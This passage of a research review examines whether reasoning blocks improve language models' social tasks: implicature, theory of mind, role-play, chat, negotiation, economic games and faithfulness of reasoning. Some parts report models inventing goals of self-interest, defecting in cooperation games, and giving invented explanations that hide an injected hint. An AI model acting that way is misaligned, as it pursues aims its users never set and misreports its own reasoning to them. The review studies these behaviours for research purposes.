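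The early rise is smaller here than in the table. Unlike the doses here, those in the table end with a stop phrase that mentions the user's limited time, which might encourage a quick, everyday reading. Larger models don't always show the rise. In Qwen3-32B, everyday readings of "some" fell from the start.

The wording of the question also matters. When "no" was the everyday answer, thinking increased Qwen3-8B's everyday readings by 22.7 points from a baseline near zero. Kou and colleagues therefore also asked models to choose whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false. In this format, thinking still reduced Qwen3-8B's everyday readings by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or", and it made 21 of 24 models more literal on at least one of the two words.

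In DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, thinking increased everyday readings of "some" by 8.9 points in V4-Pro and 16.9 in V4-Flash. However, the researchers tested these models only with yes-or-no questions, and the result might not hold in another format. Thinking increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's everyday readings by 21.2 points with yes-or-no questions but reduced them by 5.1 in the three-way choice.

### Hints and figures of speech

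Thinking had a better effect when the literal meaning of the words didn't answer the question. For example, someone considering a new job who is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" might reply that work has been boring, meaning yes. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on Circa, a collection of such indirect answers, and by 10.7 points on figurative language. None of the 14 models that Kou and colleagues tested on Circa did significantly worse with thinking.

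A conversation can call for both kinds of inference. If a user writes "Some of my friends remembered my birthday", a model that reads "some" literally could miss that others forgot. If the user writes "She didn't even text", the model has to work out why that detail matters, and thinking may help.

How the reasoning block begins can reduce the model's tendency to read literally. With thinking, Qwen3.5-9B chose the everyday reading of "some" 1.3% of the time. This rose to 44.9% when the researchers began the block with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, but only to 11.5% when they began it with a neutral sentence of the same length. The think-then-say template in *RLVER* also directs the model's attention to the other person, so a model trained with it might be less prone to literal readings than one that learned to reason on mathematics.

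Training can also change how a model reads "some" when it isn't thinking. In the OLMo-3 family, the base model used the everyday reading 75.6% of the time, which fell to 39.7% after fine-tuning on reasoning examples. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the same base model, the rate was 78.2%. But a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used the everyday reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can't detect these shifts, because they also affect its answers with thinking off.

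### Predicting how someone will react

A supportive reply depends partly on predicting how the other person will take it. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction with discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model read the original post and one comment on it, then predicted the poster's belief, emotion and intent in the unseen next reply by choosing among four options. In a separate task, it judged which of two comments had changed the poster's mind.

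The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on:

| Accuracy, thinking off → on | 4B | 35B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25.3 → 25.0 | 35.8 → 41.3 | 41.0 → 48.8 |
| Belief | 66.0 → 63.5 | 71.8 → 69.8 | 80.5 → 79.0 |
| Intent | 60.8 → 60.5 | 73.8 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 74.5 |
| More persuasive comment | 64.0 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 73.0 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotions. The smallest model scored at chance with or without thinking, possibly because it had too little skill for thinking to improve. Thinking lowered every score for belief and intent, but most of the drops were very small. The only large drop in intent was in the 35B model.

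Each percentage for emotion, belief and intent is based on 400 questions. If the two modes were equally good, gaps as large as the emotion gain at 397B or the intent loss at 35B would each occur by chance 2% to 3% of the time. With 12 comparisons in the table, one such gap would not be very surprising. The emotion questions also have the least certain answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers after reading the real replies, but each pair of the three people who read those replies agreed on the emotion only 70% to 75% of the time, compared with an average of over 90% for belief.

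Zamani and colleagues suggest that thinking helps with emotion because the cues are subtle, whereas beliefs tend to be stated more openly. This explanation would fit the results for indirect answers and figurative language. But *AffectGPT-RL* found that a model trained without thinking recognized emotions better, so thinking doesn't always help with emotion questions.

### Why the results differ

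Training is one likely reason the results differ. On ToMATO, which two of the studies used, thinking raised the score by 2.9 points in the Qwen2.5 model trained for theory of mind and lowered it by 5.7 and 1.8 points in the two Qwen3 models without that training. Rewarding correct answers makes blocks that lead to wrong answers less common, including blocks in which the model abandons a correct first impression. Qwen3's thinking mode had no such training on these questions. However, the two studies also used different models and settings, so a crossed design on ToMATO, starting from one hybrid model, would be a better test.

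Thinking length also matters for reasons other than token limits. The implicature study allowed four times as many tokens as Gong and colleagues did, and its models still moved toward the literal reading as they continued to think. But the gains on indirect answers also came from full-length thinking, so a universal cap would be a poor solution. Using one mode for everything would also be a poor solution, because on HiToM's fourth-order questions Qwen3-32B answered 49 correctly only with thinking, 39 only without it and 58 in both modes.

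Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ToMBench's belief questions from 65.6% to 83.3%. It should have helped little if beliefs were usually plain from the text, so the distinction between stated and implied cues explains less than it seems to. The word "belief" covers different tasks. In many false-belief stories, the model has to trace who saw what, while in *PERSO* it has to guess what a stranger will think of an argument.

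A better distinction may be whether the answer requires combining several facts. Identifying a false belief requires knowing who left and what happened afterward, and inferring Matthew's attitude requires knowing what he wants and what someone did. An indirect answer makes sense only when combined with the question. But the model can recognize the ordinary meaning of "some" immediately, and further reasoning mainly gives it a chance to reject that meaning. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the small losses on ToMATO don't clearly support it.

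A model can infer correctly in its reasoning block and still give the wrong reply. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that in about 15% of the thinking model's mistakes, the reasoning was right but the model then chose the wrong option. A multiple-choice test exposes this kind of error immediately. In a conversation, a model could correctly infer that a user wants comfort and still give advice, and a user who can't see the block wouldn't know that the model had understood.

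## Role-play, human-like conversation and social choices

Unlike theory-of-mind questions, tasks such as playing a pirate, chatting like a friend or sharing money with a stranger have no correct answer. Reasoning can affect replies to these tasks in at least three ways. The model may find better content, such as a detail from its character's past that suits the moment. Its tone may change, usually becoming more formal. It may also make a different choice, such as keeping the money instead of sharing it. A single overall score can hide these effects, because a gain in content can cancel out a loss in tone.

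### Prompted reasoning in role-play

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks, comparing direct replies, prompted reasoning and models built to reason. Seventeen models replied both directly and with prompted reasoning, so the comparison between those two conditions holds the weights fixed.

Prompted reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. These are averages of the published scores for the 17 models on three of the six:

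| Benchmark and measure | Direct | Prompted reasoning | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR, choosing a character's motive (% correct) | 52.5 | 42.8 | 1 of 17 |
| CharacterEval, score from a reward model | 2.53 | 2.52 | 7 of 17 |
| RoleBench, word overlap with reference replies (one English test set) | 19.5 | 22.8 | 16 of 17 |

Tone can't explain the large loss on CroSS-MR, because the model only picks an option. Either reasoning led models to pick the wrong motive, or the scoring software misread some of the longer outputs. Results on SocialBench, another multiple-choice benchmark, make a scoring problem plausible. On its English questions about what a character knows, prompted reasoning raised Gemma-2-27B's score from 77.7% to 93.4% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 83.1% to 46.1%.

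CharacterEval is more informative about tone because its reward model scores 12 qualities separately. With reasoning, human-likeness fell in 12 of the 17 models. Accuracy rose in eight, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, human-likeness dropped from 3.11 to 2.75, while accuracy barely changed, from 2.98 to 2.96. In many models, then, the replies sounded less human without becoming less accurate.

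Models built for reasoning also tended to do poorly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 2.69 on CharacterEval, compared with 2.96 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But the two models have different weights, and the extra training may have harmed role-play whether or not the model reasons before replying.

### Attention diversion and style drift

Feng and colleagues examined cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with reasoning, and they attributed the decline to two causes. In attention diversion, the model loses track of its role and focuses on solving the problem. In style drift, its reasoning becomes formal and orderly where the character calls for something vivid. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tried to fix both in *Thinking in Character*.

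Suppose a user tells a model playing the pirate Jack Sparrow that someone has stolen his ship. With attention diversion, the reasoning block might list the harbor, possible witnesses and the authorities, and the reply might recommend reporting the theft, which is sensible advice but out of character. With style drift, the reasoning takes the role into account but is written in a businesslike style, and the reply has the wrong tone for Sparrow, such as "I am confident that I will recover the vessel."

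Real replies can be harder to judge than these invented ones. In an example from Feng and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo played Sparrow. When it replied directly, it said the ship was only "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it promised to steal her back. The researchers prefer the first reply, though the second also sounds like a pirate.

### Reasoning in the character's voice

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on role-play with and without reasoning. They trained one reasoning version on a reasoning model's usual reasoning and replies. For the in-character version, they told the reasoning model to reason from the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motivation. They then trained the in-character model to prefer factual reasoning in analytical scenes and reasoning that draws on the character's knowledge in vivid ones.

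| Training | Test | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Direct | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| No reasoning | Prompted to reason | 3.19 | 57.8 |
| Generic reasoning | Reasoning suppressed | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| Generic reasoning | With reasoning | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| In-character reasoning | With reasoning | 3.69 | 65.4 |

The first four rows form a crossed design. On CharacterBench, which tests how well a model keeps up a persona, the model trained on generic reasoning gained 0.38 points when it replied with reasoning and 0.30 when it replied without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training. However, the training replies also differed, so the model may simply have learned from better examples.

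In-character reasoning did better than generic reasoning on both benchmarks. Tang and colleagues did not test the in-character model with its reasoning suppressed, so its advantage could also come from training. One of their comparison systems has exactly the same 13 CharacterBench scores as the model trained without reasoning, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

They also varied how much the generic model reasoned. To extend its reasoning, they replaced the end of the block with words such as "wait":

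| Measure | None | Short | Full | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Memory consistency | 3.69 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 2.59 |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 2.93 | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.53 |
| Detecting humor and sarcasm | 75.0 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 59.0 |

Full reasoning made the model more accurate on facts but less empathetic and worse at recognizing jokes. Reasoning in the character's voice raised fact accuracy further, to 2.54, but only partly reversed the losses. Empathetic responsiveness rose to 2.79, still below the score without reasoning, and humor detection stayed at 67.5. In *RLVER*, however, a reasoning block trained for emotional support was associated with more empathy, so the loss probably depends on what the model learned to use its reasoning for.

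### Human-like chat

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on conversation in Chinese that resembles texting with a friend, in which people send short messages, remember what the friend said, and sometimes wait before answering. Each system played 100 roles opposite a fixed partner model. At each step it chose what to write, how long to wait before sending it, and whether to stay silent.

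A judge model scored each message for naturalness, concision, persona, knowledge limits and rhythm. It also scored the whole conversation for consistency, fit with the situation, emotional fit, initiative and development. Four pairs of systems share the same weights and differ only in whether thinking is on:

| Thinking off → on | Overall (out of 100) | Individual messages | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
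| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.3 → 86.3 | 0.863 → 0.937 | 0.622 → 0.789 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.7 → 95.5 | 0.961 → 0.946 | 0.852 → 0.964 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.0 → 91.6 | 0.951 → 0.934 | 0.849 → 0.897 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 94.8 → 96.3 | 0.979 → 0.981 | 0.917 → 0.944 |

Thinking improved the whole-conversation score in all four models, mainly by helping them keep track of what the two people had said. For Qwen3.6-27B, consistency rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Emotional fit, which includes offering comfort before solutions when needed, also rose in all four models.

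In the two middle-sized models, individual messages got slightly worse in concision and rhythm. Qwen3.6-27B's rhythm score fell from 0.968 to 0.921, and its concision score fell from 0.970 to 0.937. Its naturalness score, which covers colloquial style, dropped by less than 0.01, and its persona score went up. This style drift is milder than in the pirate example, with messages that are too long or badly paced but still sound casual.

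The averages leave out conversations with fatal errors, such as a model revealing that it is an AI. The published percentages imply that the judge excluded one to nine conversations per model with thinking off and at most one with it on, so the table may slightly understate the benefit of thinking. However, the conversations run on a virtual clock, so the benchmark doesn't count the time a real user would wait while the model thinks.

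Song and colleagues also trained two of these models for human-like chat. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3.6-27B's conversations that passed every check rose from 16% to 39% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They did not test the trained 27B model with thinking off, or the trained 9B model with thinking on, so these results can't separate the effect of the reasoning block from the effect of training.

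### Deciding how much to reason

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose how much to reason before each turn, since some turns, such as a goodbye, need no strategy. They used Sotopia, an environment in which two models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation. A judge model, GPT-4o, scores how well each character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. The overall score averages this with six other measures, including material gains and the effect on the characters' relationship.

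The model chooses among four modes of increasing depth. In the first, it replies immediately. In the second, it reasons about the other person's intent and its own style. The third adds the conversation's history, the character's goal and a strategy. In the fourth, the model proposes several strategies and predicts how each would turn out.

This setup can compare replies with and without reasoning in the same group of outputs, unlike training under a think-then-say template. The researchers' algorithm, AMPO, adds a second advantage, based on the average reward for each mode, to GRPO's usual one. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, AMPO favors the shorter modes.

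Wang and colleagues also trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that always used the same mode. On Sotopia's 70 hard tasks, the results were:

| Mode | Goal | Overall | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 7.08 | 3.40 | 101 |
| Intent and style | 7.28 | 2.80 | 572 |
| History, goal and strategy added | 7.43 | 3.12 | 736 |
| Several strategies compared | 7.62 | 3.31 | 972 |
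| Chosen at each turn | 7.85 | 3.54 | 647 |

More reasoning helped the characters achieve their goals, but every fixed amount of reasoning gave a lower overall score than none. The overall score averages seven measures, so the six other than the goal measure must have fallen by a total of about 1.2 points between the first and fourth rows. The reward during training depended on progress toward the goal, so the reasoning may have taught the model to pursue the goal at the expense of everything else. That would be a change in what the model decides to do, but someone looking only at the goal score would see only an improvement.

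The adaptive model avoided most of this trade-off. It achieved its goals more often than any fixed version, and the total of its other six scores was about the same as without reasoning. It used the deepest mode for 53% of the first four turns and replied immediately in half of the turns from the 14th on. When trained with ordinary GRPO, the model came to use the deepest mode almost all the time.

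This is close to a matched ablation, though the versions probably also learned from different example replies. Three people preferred the adaptive model to several other trained systems, but they did not compare it with the version that never reasons.

Models that had learned to reason on other tasks did worse in Sotopia than their conventional counterparts. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.86 for goals, compared with 6.34 for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o1 scored 5.69, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. The models in each pair have different weights, but the results fit the pattern in general chat, where reasoning trained on mathematics transferred poorly to conversation.

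### Giving and keeping

Economic games isolate the decision itself, since tone earns no points. In a public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally. If k of the other players contribute, a player ends up with:

- 50 × (k + 1) by contributing
- 100 + 50 × k by keeping the points

Whatever the others do, a player ends up with 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. Yet if all four players contribute, each ends up with 200, and if nobody does, each ends up with 100. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same conflict between individual and group interest for two players.

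Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play single rounds of several such games, 100 times each. These are the percentages of trials in which they cooperated:

| Comparison | Same weights? | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct → 15 prompted steps | Yes | Not tested | 96 → 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Yes | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
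| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | No | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | No | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts in the two that hold the weights fixed. Prompted reasoning made GPT-4o keep its points most of the time, while Claude still cooperated almost always when it reasoned. The huge gap between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore come as much from other differences in training as from reasoning. But in the dictator game, where a player decides how much of 100 points to give away, Claude's average gift fell from 41 points to 32.

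The prompts never told the models to earn as much as possible. In one trial, GPT-4o wrote a list of reasoning steps that ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. A model can introduce a goal in its reasoning that the user never mentioned, and may then follow it.

Keeping the points is defensible in a single round with strangers, but it does more damage over time. When Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difference in public goods games where players could join an institution that punishes free riders. Conventional models almost never kept their points while others contributed,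 and reasoning models did so much more often. Both comparisons are between different models.

Later results cast doubt on a general link between reasoning and selfishness. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version, a negligible difference. Across all models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

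Newer reasoning models also seem to adapt their choices more closely to the game they are playing. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired models with scripted opponents for 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They compared three older models without reasoning to three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The newer models relied mainly on the opponent's strategy and reputation, and responded to its facial expressions only in some conditions. In a control game where cooperating is always the best choice, they cooperated almost every time, which the older models had not done reliably.

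The newer models differed most in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. Some kept cooperating, and others consistently defected. Affonso found the same split in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. A model can reason that defecting is now safe and still cooperate, so the effect of reasoning on a decision depends partly on the values the model learned in training.

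## Whether the content of the reasoning matters

If a model reasons that defecting is safe but then cooperates, it has not done what its reasoning suggested. Yet the usual explanation of why a reasoning block helps is that the model plans its reply in the block and then follows the plan. *EchoChat* (2026), on spoken emotional support, gives a typical example. For an exhausted user, the model writes in its block that it will soothe and validate the user and briefly offer companionship. It then tells the user that feeling this way makes sense and offers to listen.

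The block and the reply match, but the model might have replied the same way without writing a plan. To find out, researchers have to change the block and see whether the reply changes.

### The planning explanation and its rivals

The planning explanation has three premises:

1. Training with a reasoning block improves replies.
2. The improvement depends on what the block says.
3. What the block says is a plan, and the reply carries it out.

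The first premise has fair support in general chat but doesn't hold everywhere, since *AffectGPT-RL* found better emotion recognition without thinking. Even where it holds, there are other possible explanations:

- **Extra computation:** each token in the block means another run of the model before the reply begins, so any tokens would help.
- **A shift in style:** having a block changes how the model writes its reply, whatever the block contains.
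- **A benefit during learning:** the block helps the model discover better replies in training, and afterwards the model can write them without it.

Several of these could be true at once. The second premise could also be true without the third, if the block helps by recording a useful fact and the rest of it doesn't affect the reply.

### Putting a thought into the block

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the second premise by inserting sentences into the reasoning of three models. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which the models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

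The inserted hint told the model to leave the item out. An "extreme" hint gave an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, and a "plausible" one gave a milder reason, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued reasoning and wrote its list. With 100 lists per request, model and condition, the experiment produced 45,000 outputs. The hit rate is the share of lists that include the expected item:

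| Model | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Extra computation can't easily explain drops of 56 to 93 points, because the models wrote a reasoning block in every condition. The content of a block can therefore control a reply. But the hints were direct orders, and leaving an item off a list is easy. The experiment doesn't show that the models' own reasoning improves their replies.

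Asking the models wouldn't settle this either. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged an extreme hint in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. They usually invented another reason, such as wanting a list that covered more fields.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined models' own reasoning about whether to refuse requests. The researchers cut the reasoning off before and after each point where it switched between refusing and complying, then generated 100 replies from each cut. Most switches did not significantly change how often the model refused. A model can therefore follow a sentence inserted into its reasoning even though much of the reasoning it writes itself does not affect its decision.

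### Exchanging reasoning between versions of a model

Another test gives one model the reasoning of another. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this with two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Each version solved 100 addition problems, and Dalton then gave its reasoning, without the final answer, to both versions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

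| Version that answers | No reasoning | Reasoning from the earlier version | Reasoning from the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 99 | 89 | 96 |
| Later | 98 | 91 | 95 |

Both versions did better with the later version's reasoning than with the earlier version's, so the content of the reasoning mattered. But they did best with no reasoning, because these sums were easy and the reasoning sometimes contained mistakes. In 10 problems, the earlier version's reasoning led to a wrong answer, although both versions could answer correctly without it. Given that reasoning, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer all 10 times and the later version 7 times.

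On a harder set that included six-digit sums, reasoning raised the later version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% among the problems it finished both with and without reasoning. But reasoning can also mislead if it contains a mistake, such as a wrong sum or, in conversation, perhaps a misjudged emotion.

Dalton also found that a single step may look unimportant because another step contains the same information. Hiding a step that used a carried digit, by preventing the model from attending to it, disrupted the model's answers about as much as hiding a random step. Hiding both that step and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the later version's answers more than hiding a random pair. Studies that remove one sentence at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of content.

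Other experiments that replaced a model's reasoning on mathematics and programming tasks support the second premise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) swapped reasoning between languages on mathematics problems. Reasoning from languages with little training data lowered accuracy on problems in widely used languages, while the opposite swap could raise accuracy. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) replaced a trained coding model's reasoning with padding and found a moderate drop in performance.

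### Changing the reasoning that a model learns from

For creative writing, the closest evidence comes from changing the training data. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) started with finished texts and worked backwards to reasoning that could have led to them. A language model drafted a plan for each text, then rewrote the plan one segment at a time. The software kept whichever version made the finished text most predictable. The prompts also encouraged reflective phrases such as "Hmm, maybe I can".

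The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 of these examples, along with reasoning on mathematics, code and science. They then changed the data and trained it again:

| Training data | Creative writing (HelloBench) | Literature and arts (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.48 | 70.57 |
| First drafts of the reasoning | 84.48 | 65.66 |
| No prompts for reflective phrases | 82.80 | 62.04 |
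| None of the 20,000 examples | 73.73 | 57.72 |

The largest drop is the least informative because removing the examples also removes the finished texts, which could by themselves teach a model to write well. In the two middle rows, the texts stay and the reasoning changes, so those rows are better evidence that the kind of reasoning matters.

These results don't show that planning is what matters. Reflective phrases such as "hmm" aren't plans, yet removing them lowered both scores more than using first drafts did. Without these phrases, the model's reasoning relied on a few stock expressions such as "first" and "next". The model may have learned a more rigid style that carried over to its stories. Its score for academic and engineering writing barely changed, from 72.20 to 71.68, which also fits an effect on style. All of these scores come from judge models, with one score for each version.

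### Tokens without useful content

If extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning, longer reasoning should help even when it adds nothing new. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this on 25 models. They sampled many solutions to each problem and paired a short solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, the longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average, while those from models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning were 1.9 points more accurate.

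Where length did help, the extra text in the successful solutions more often checked the work. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference. In a second experiment, Wang and Reid removed the numbers from short and detailed versions of the same reasoning. The detailed versions led to more correct answers, but filler of the same length did not.

Some recent models benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted fixed sequences, such as numbers or animal names, before the answers of 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points.

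The gains depended on the filler, the task and the model, so the number of tokens can't fully explain them. Some filler also changed how a model wrote. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of multiplication problems without filler but almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colors, when it wrote long outputs instead of using the short answer format. This is the clearest case of a shift in style, since the lists were unrelated to the problems.

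The content and style of the reasoning can both affect the reply. In Kou and colleagues' study of the word "some", a neutral opening sentence changed the model's readings slightly, while one of the same length about the speaker's meaning changed them far more.

Extra computation probably matters less in conversation than in these tests, which allow only a short answer. A 50-word reply already requires dozens of runs of the model. The reply's first few words might still benefit, because the model generates them before the rest of the reply.

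### When the benefit comes from learning

A reasoning block could matter during training and be unnecessary later. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) argues that models can learn some difficult tasks by gradually absorbing written steps into their weights, even when learning to answer directly is hard. How well this worked varied with the task and the training method.

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), models learned an inference task in fewer steps when more of their training examples included reasoning. But these models also gained more from reasoning when tested, so a model can learn faster with reasoning and still depend on it.

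A trained model can also have thoughts whose content it doesn't use. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model with latent (unwritten) thoughts. Replacing them with a fixed set of numbers or random noise had almost no effect on how often the model chose legal moves, before or after reinforcement learning.

The evidence from conversation is mixed. In role-play, a model trained on generic reasoning kept most of its gain when it replied without reasoning. In general chat, forcing a model trained with thinking to stop thinking early lowered its score below that of a model trained without thinking.

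### Useful reasoning that isn't valid

The third premise requires the reply to follow from the reasoning. In mathematics, a program can check this by comparing each written step with the problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models using only valid reasoning on synthetic word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

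The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23, the hardest level. Just over half of the invalid solutions had no arithmetic or formatting errors but used the wrong quantities or named ones that weren't in the problem. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged reasoning. "Swapped" reasoning belonged to a different problem. In "shuffled" reasoning, the words and numbers in the first part of the solution were in random order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

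| Reasoning used in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped reasoning gave the model extra tokens but no relevant content, and it did no better than a model with no reasoning. This is evidence against extra computation as the explanation for the benefit of reasoning, at least in models of this size. Lightly shuffled reasoning worked as well as valid reasoning, although none of it passed the checks. Reasoning can therefore contain useful information without being a valid solution.

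These models have only 124 million parameters, and the checks don't show what the models computed internally. The warning for conversation is that a good reply doesn't show that the plan before it was sound or that the model followed it.

A plan can also match a reply because the plan was written afterwards. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* created training data by giving a language model a supporter's finished reply and having it describe how the supporter had arrived at it. A model trained on such examples may learn to follow its plans, but the examples aren't evidence that planning made the original replies good.

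### What image generators do with a plan

Xu and colleagues tested the planning explanation most directly, but for images. Their main benchmark describes an object without naming it, such as "a bird embodying French heritage". The table shows how different text in the block changed the image score, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with no block:

| Text in the block | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
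|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of equal length | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own reasoning | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One informative sentence from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |

Filler did not help or made results worse. A single sentence that named the object and gave a few details did about as well as the system's own reasoning, which was roughly three to four times as long. Qwen3-8B, which wrote these sentences, had no connection to the first two systems, but it also wrote the longer plan in the third. The sentence showed no advantage over T2I-R1's own reasoning with a second judge model, so the safest conclusion is that they are equally good.

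In BAGEL, reasoning helped mainly by identifying the object. Inserting the system's own name for it added 0.33 points when the name was right and 0.05 when it was wrong. Reasoning added nothing when the system already drew a good image without a block.

The generators also carried out only parts of a plan. When a plan specified an object's color, BAGEL produced that color much more often than by chance. Specifying the number of objects helped a little, and specifying which object was on the left hardly helped. Asking for no bottle made a bottle more likely. The same requests also failed when they were in the user's prompt, so the generator seems to have been unable to carry them out wherever they appeared.

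These results only partly apply to conversation. An image generator receives the block through a separate channel and learned to draw from captions. SDXL's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, so cutting off the rest of the plan left 272 of 286 images identical. A language model writes the block and the reply as one text and can refer back to any part of the block. It may therefore follow details that don't affect an image generator's output, as the list experiment suggests.

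It is worth testing whether most of a reasoning block's value comes from one or two points, such as the observation about the missing text in the birthday example.

### An experiment for conversation

Researchers could test whether the content of the reasoning matters by taking a chat model trained with a reasoning block, keeping its weights fixed and changing only the text in the block. The model would reply to each user message five times, each time after a different block: its own, one written for another user, filler of equal length, a one-line summary of its own, and an empty one. The software would close each block immediately so the model couldn't add reasoning to it. People would then rate the replies without seeing the blocks.

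Each explanation predicts a different pattern of replies, compared with those written after the model's own block:

| Explanation | Another user's block | Filler | Summary | Empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Worse | Worse | As good | Worse |
| Extra computation | As good | As good | Worse | Worse |
| Shift in style | As good | As good | As good | Worse |
| Benefit only during learning | As good | As good | As good | As good |

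Real results would probably be less clear-cut. A block about someone else's divorce could mislead the model into a worse reply than it would give with no reasoning. Filler could disrupt the reply's format, as it did in Qwen3.5-397B, so the experiment should include several kinds of filler. An empty block may be unfamiliar to a model that has always written a full one.

If the summary worked as well as the full block, researchers would still need to know whether it served as a plan for the reply or a reminder about the user. They could test this by changing "hold off on advice" to "suggest messaging her" and counting how many replies contain advice. An increase would support the third premise. If the model responded only to the observation about the missing text, the block would be more of a reminder than a plan.

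The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If people preferred replies written after the model's own block 60% of the time, about 260 comparisons, each with a different user message, would give a 90% chance of detecting that preference.

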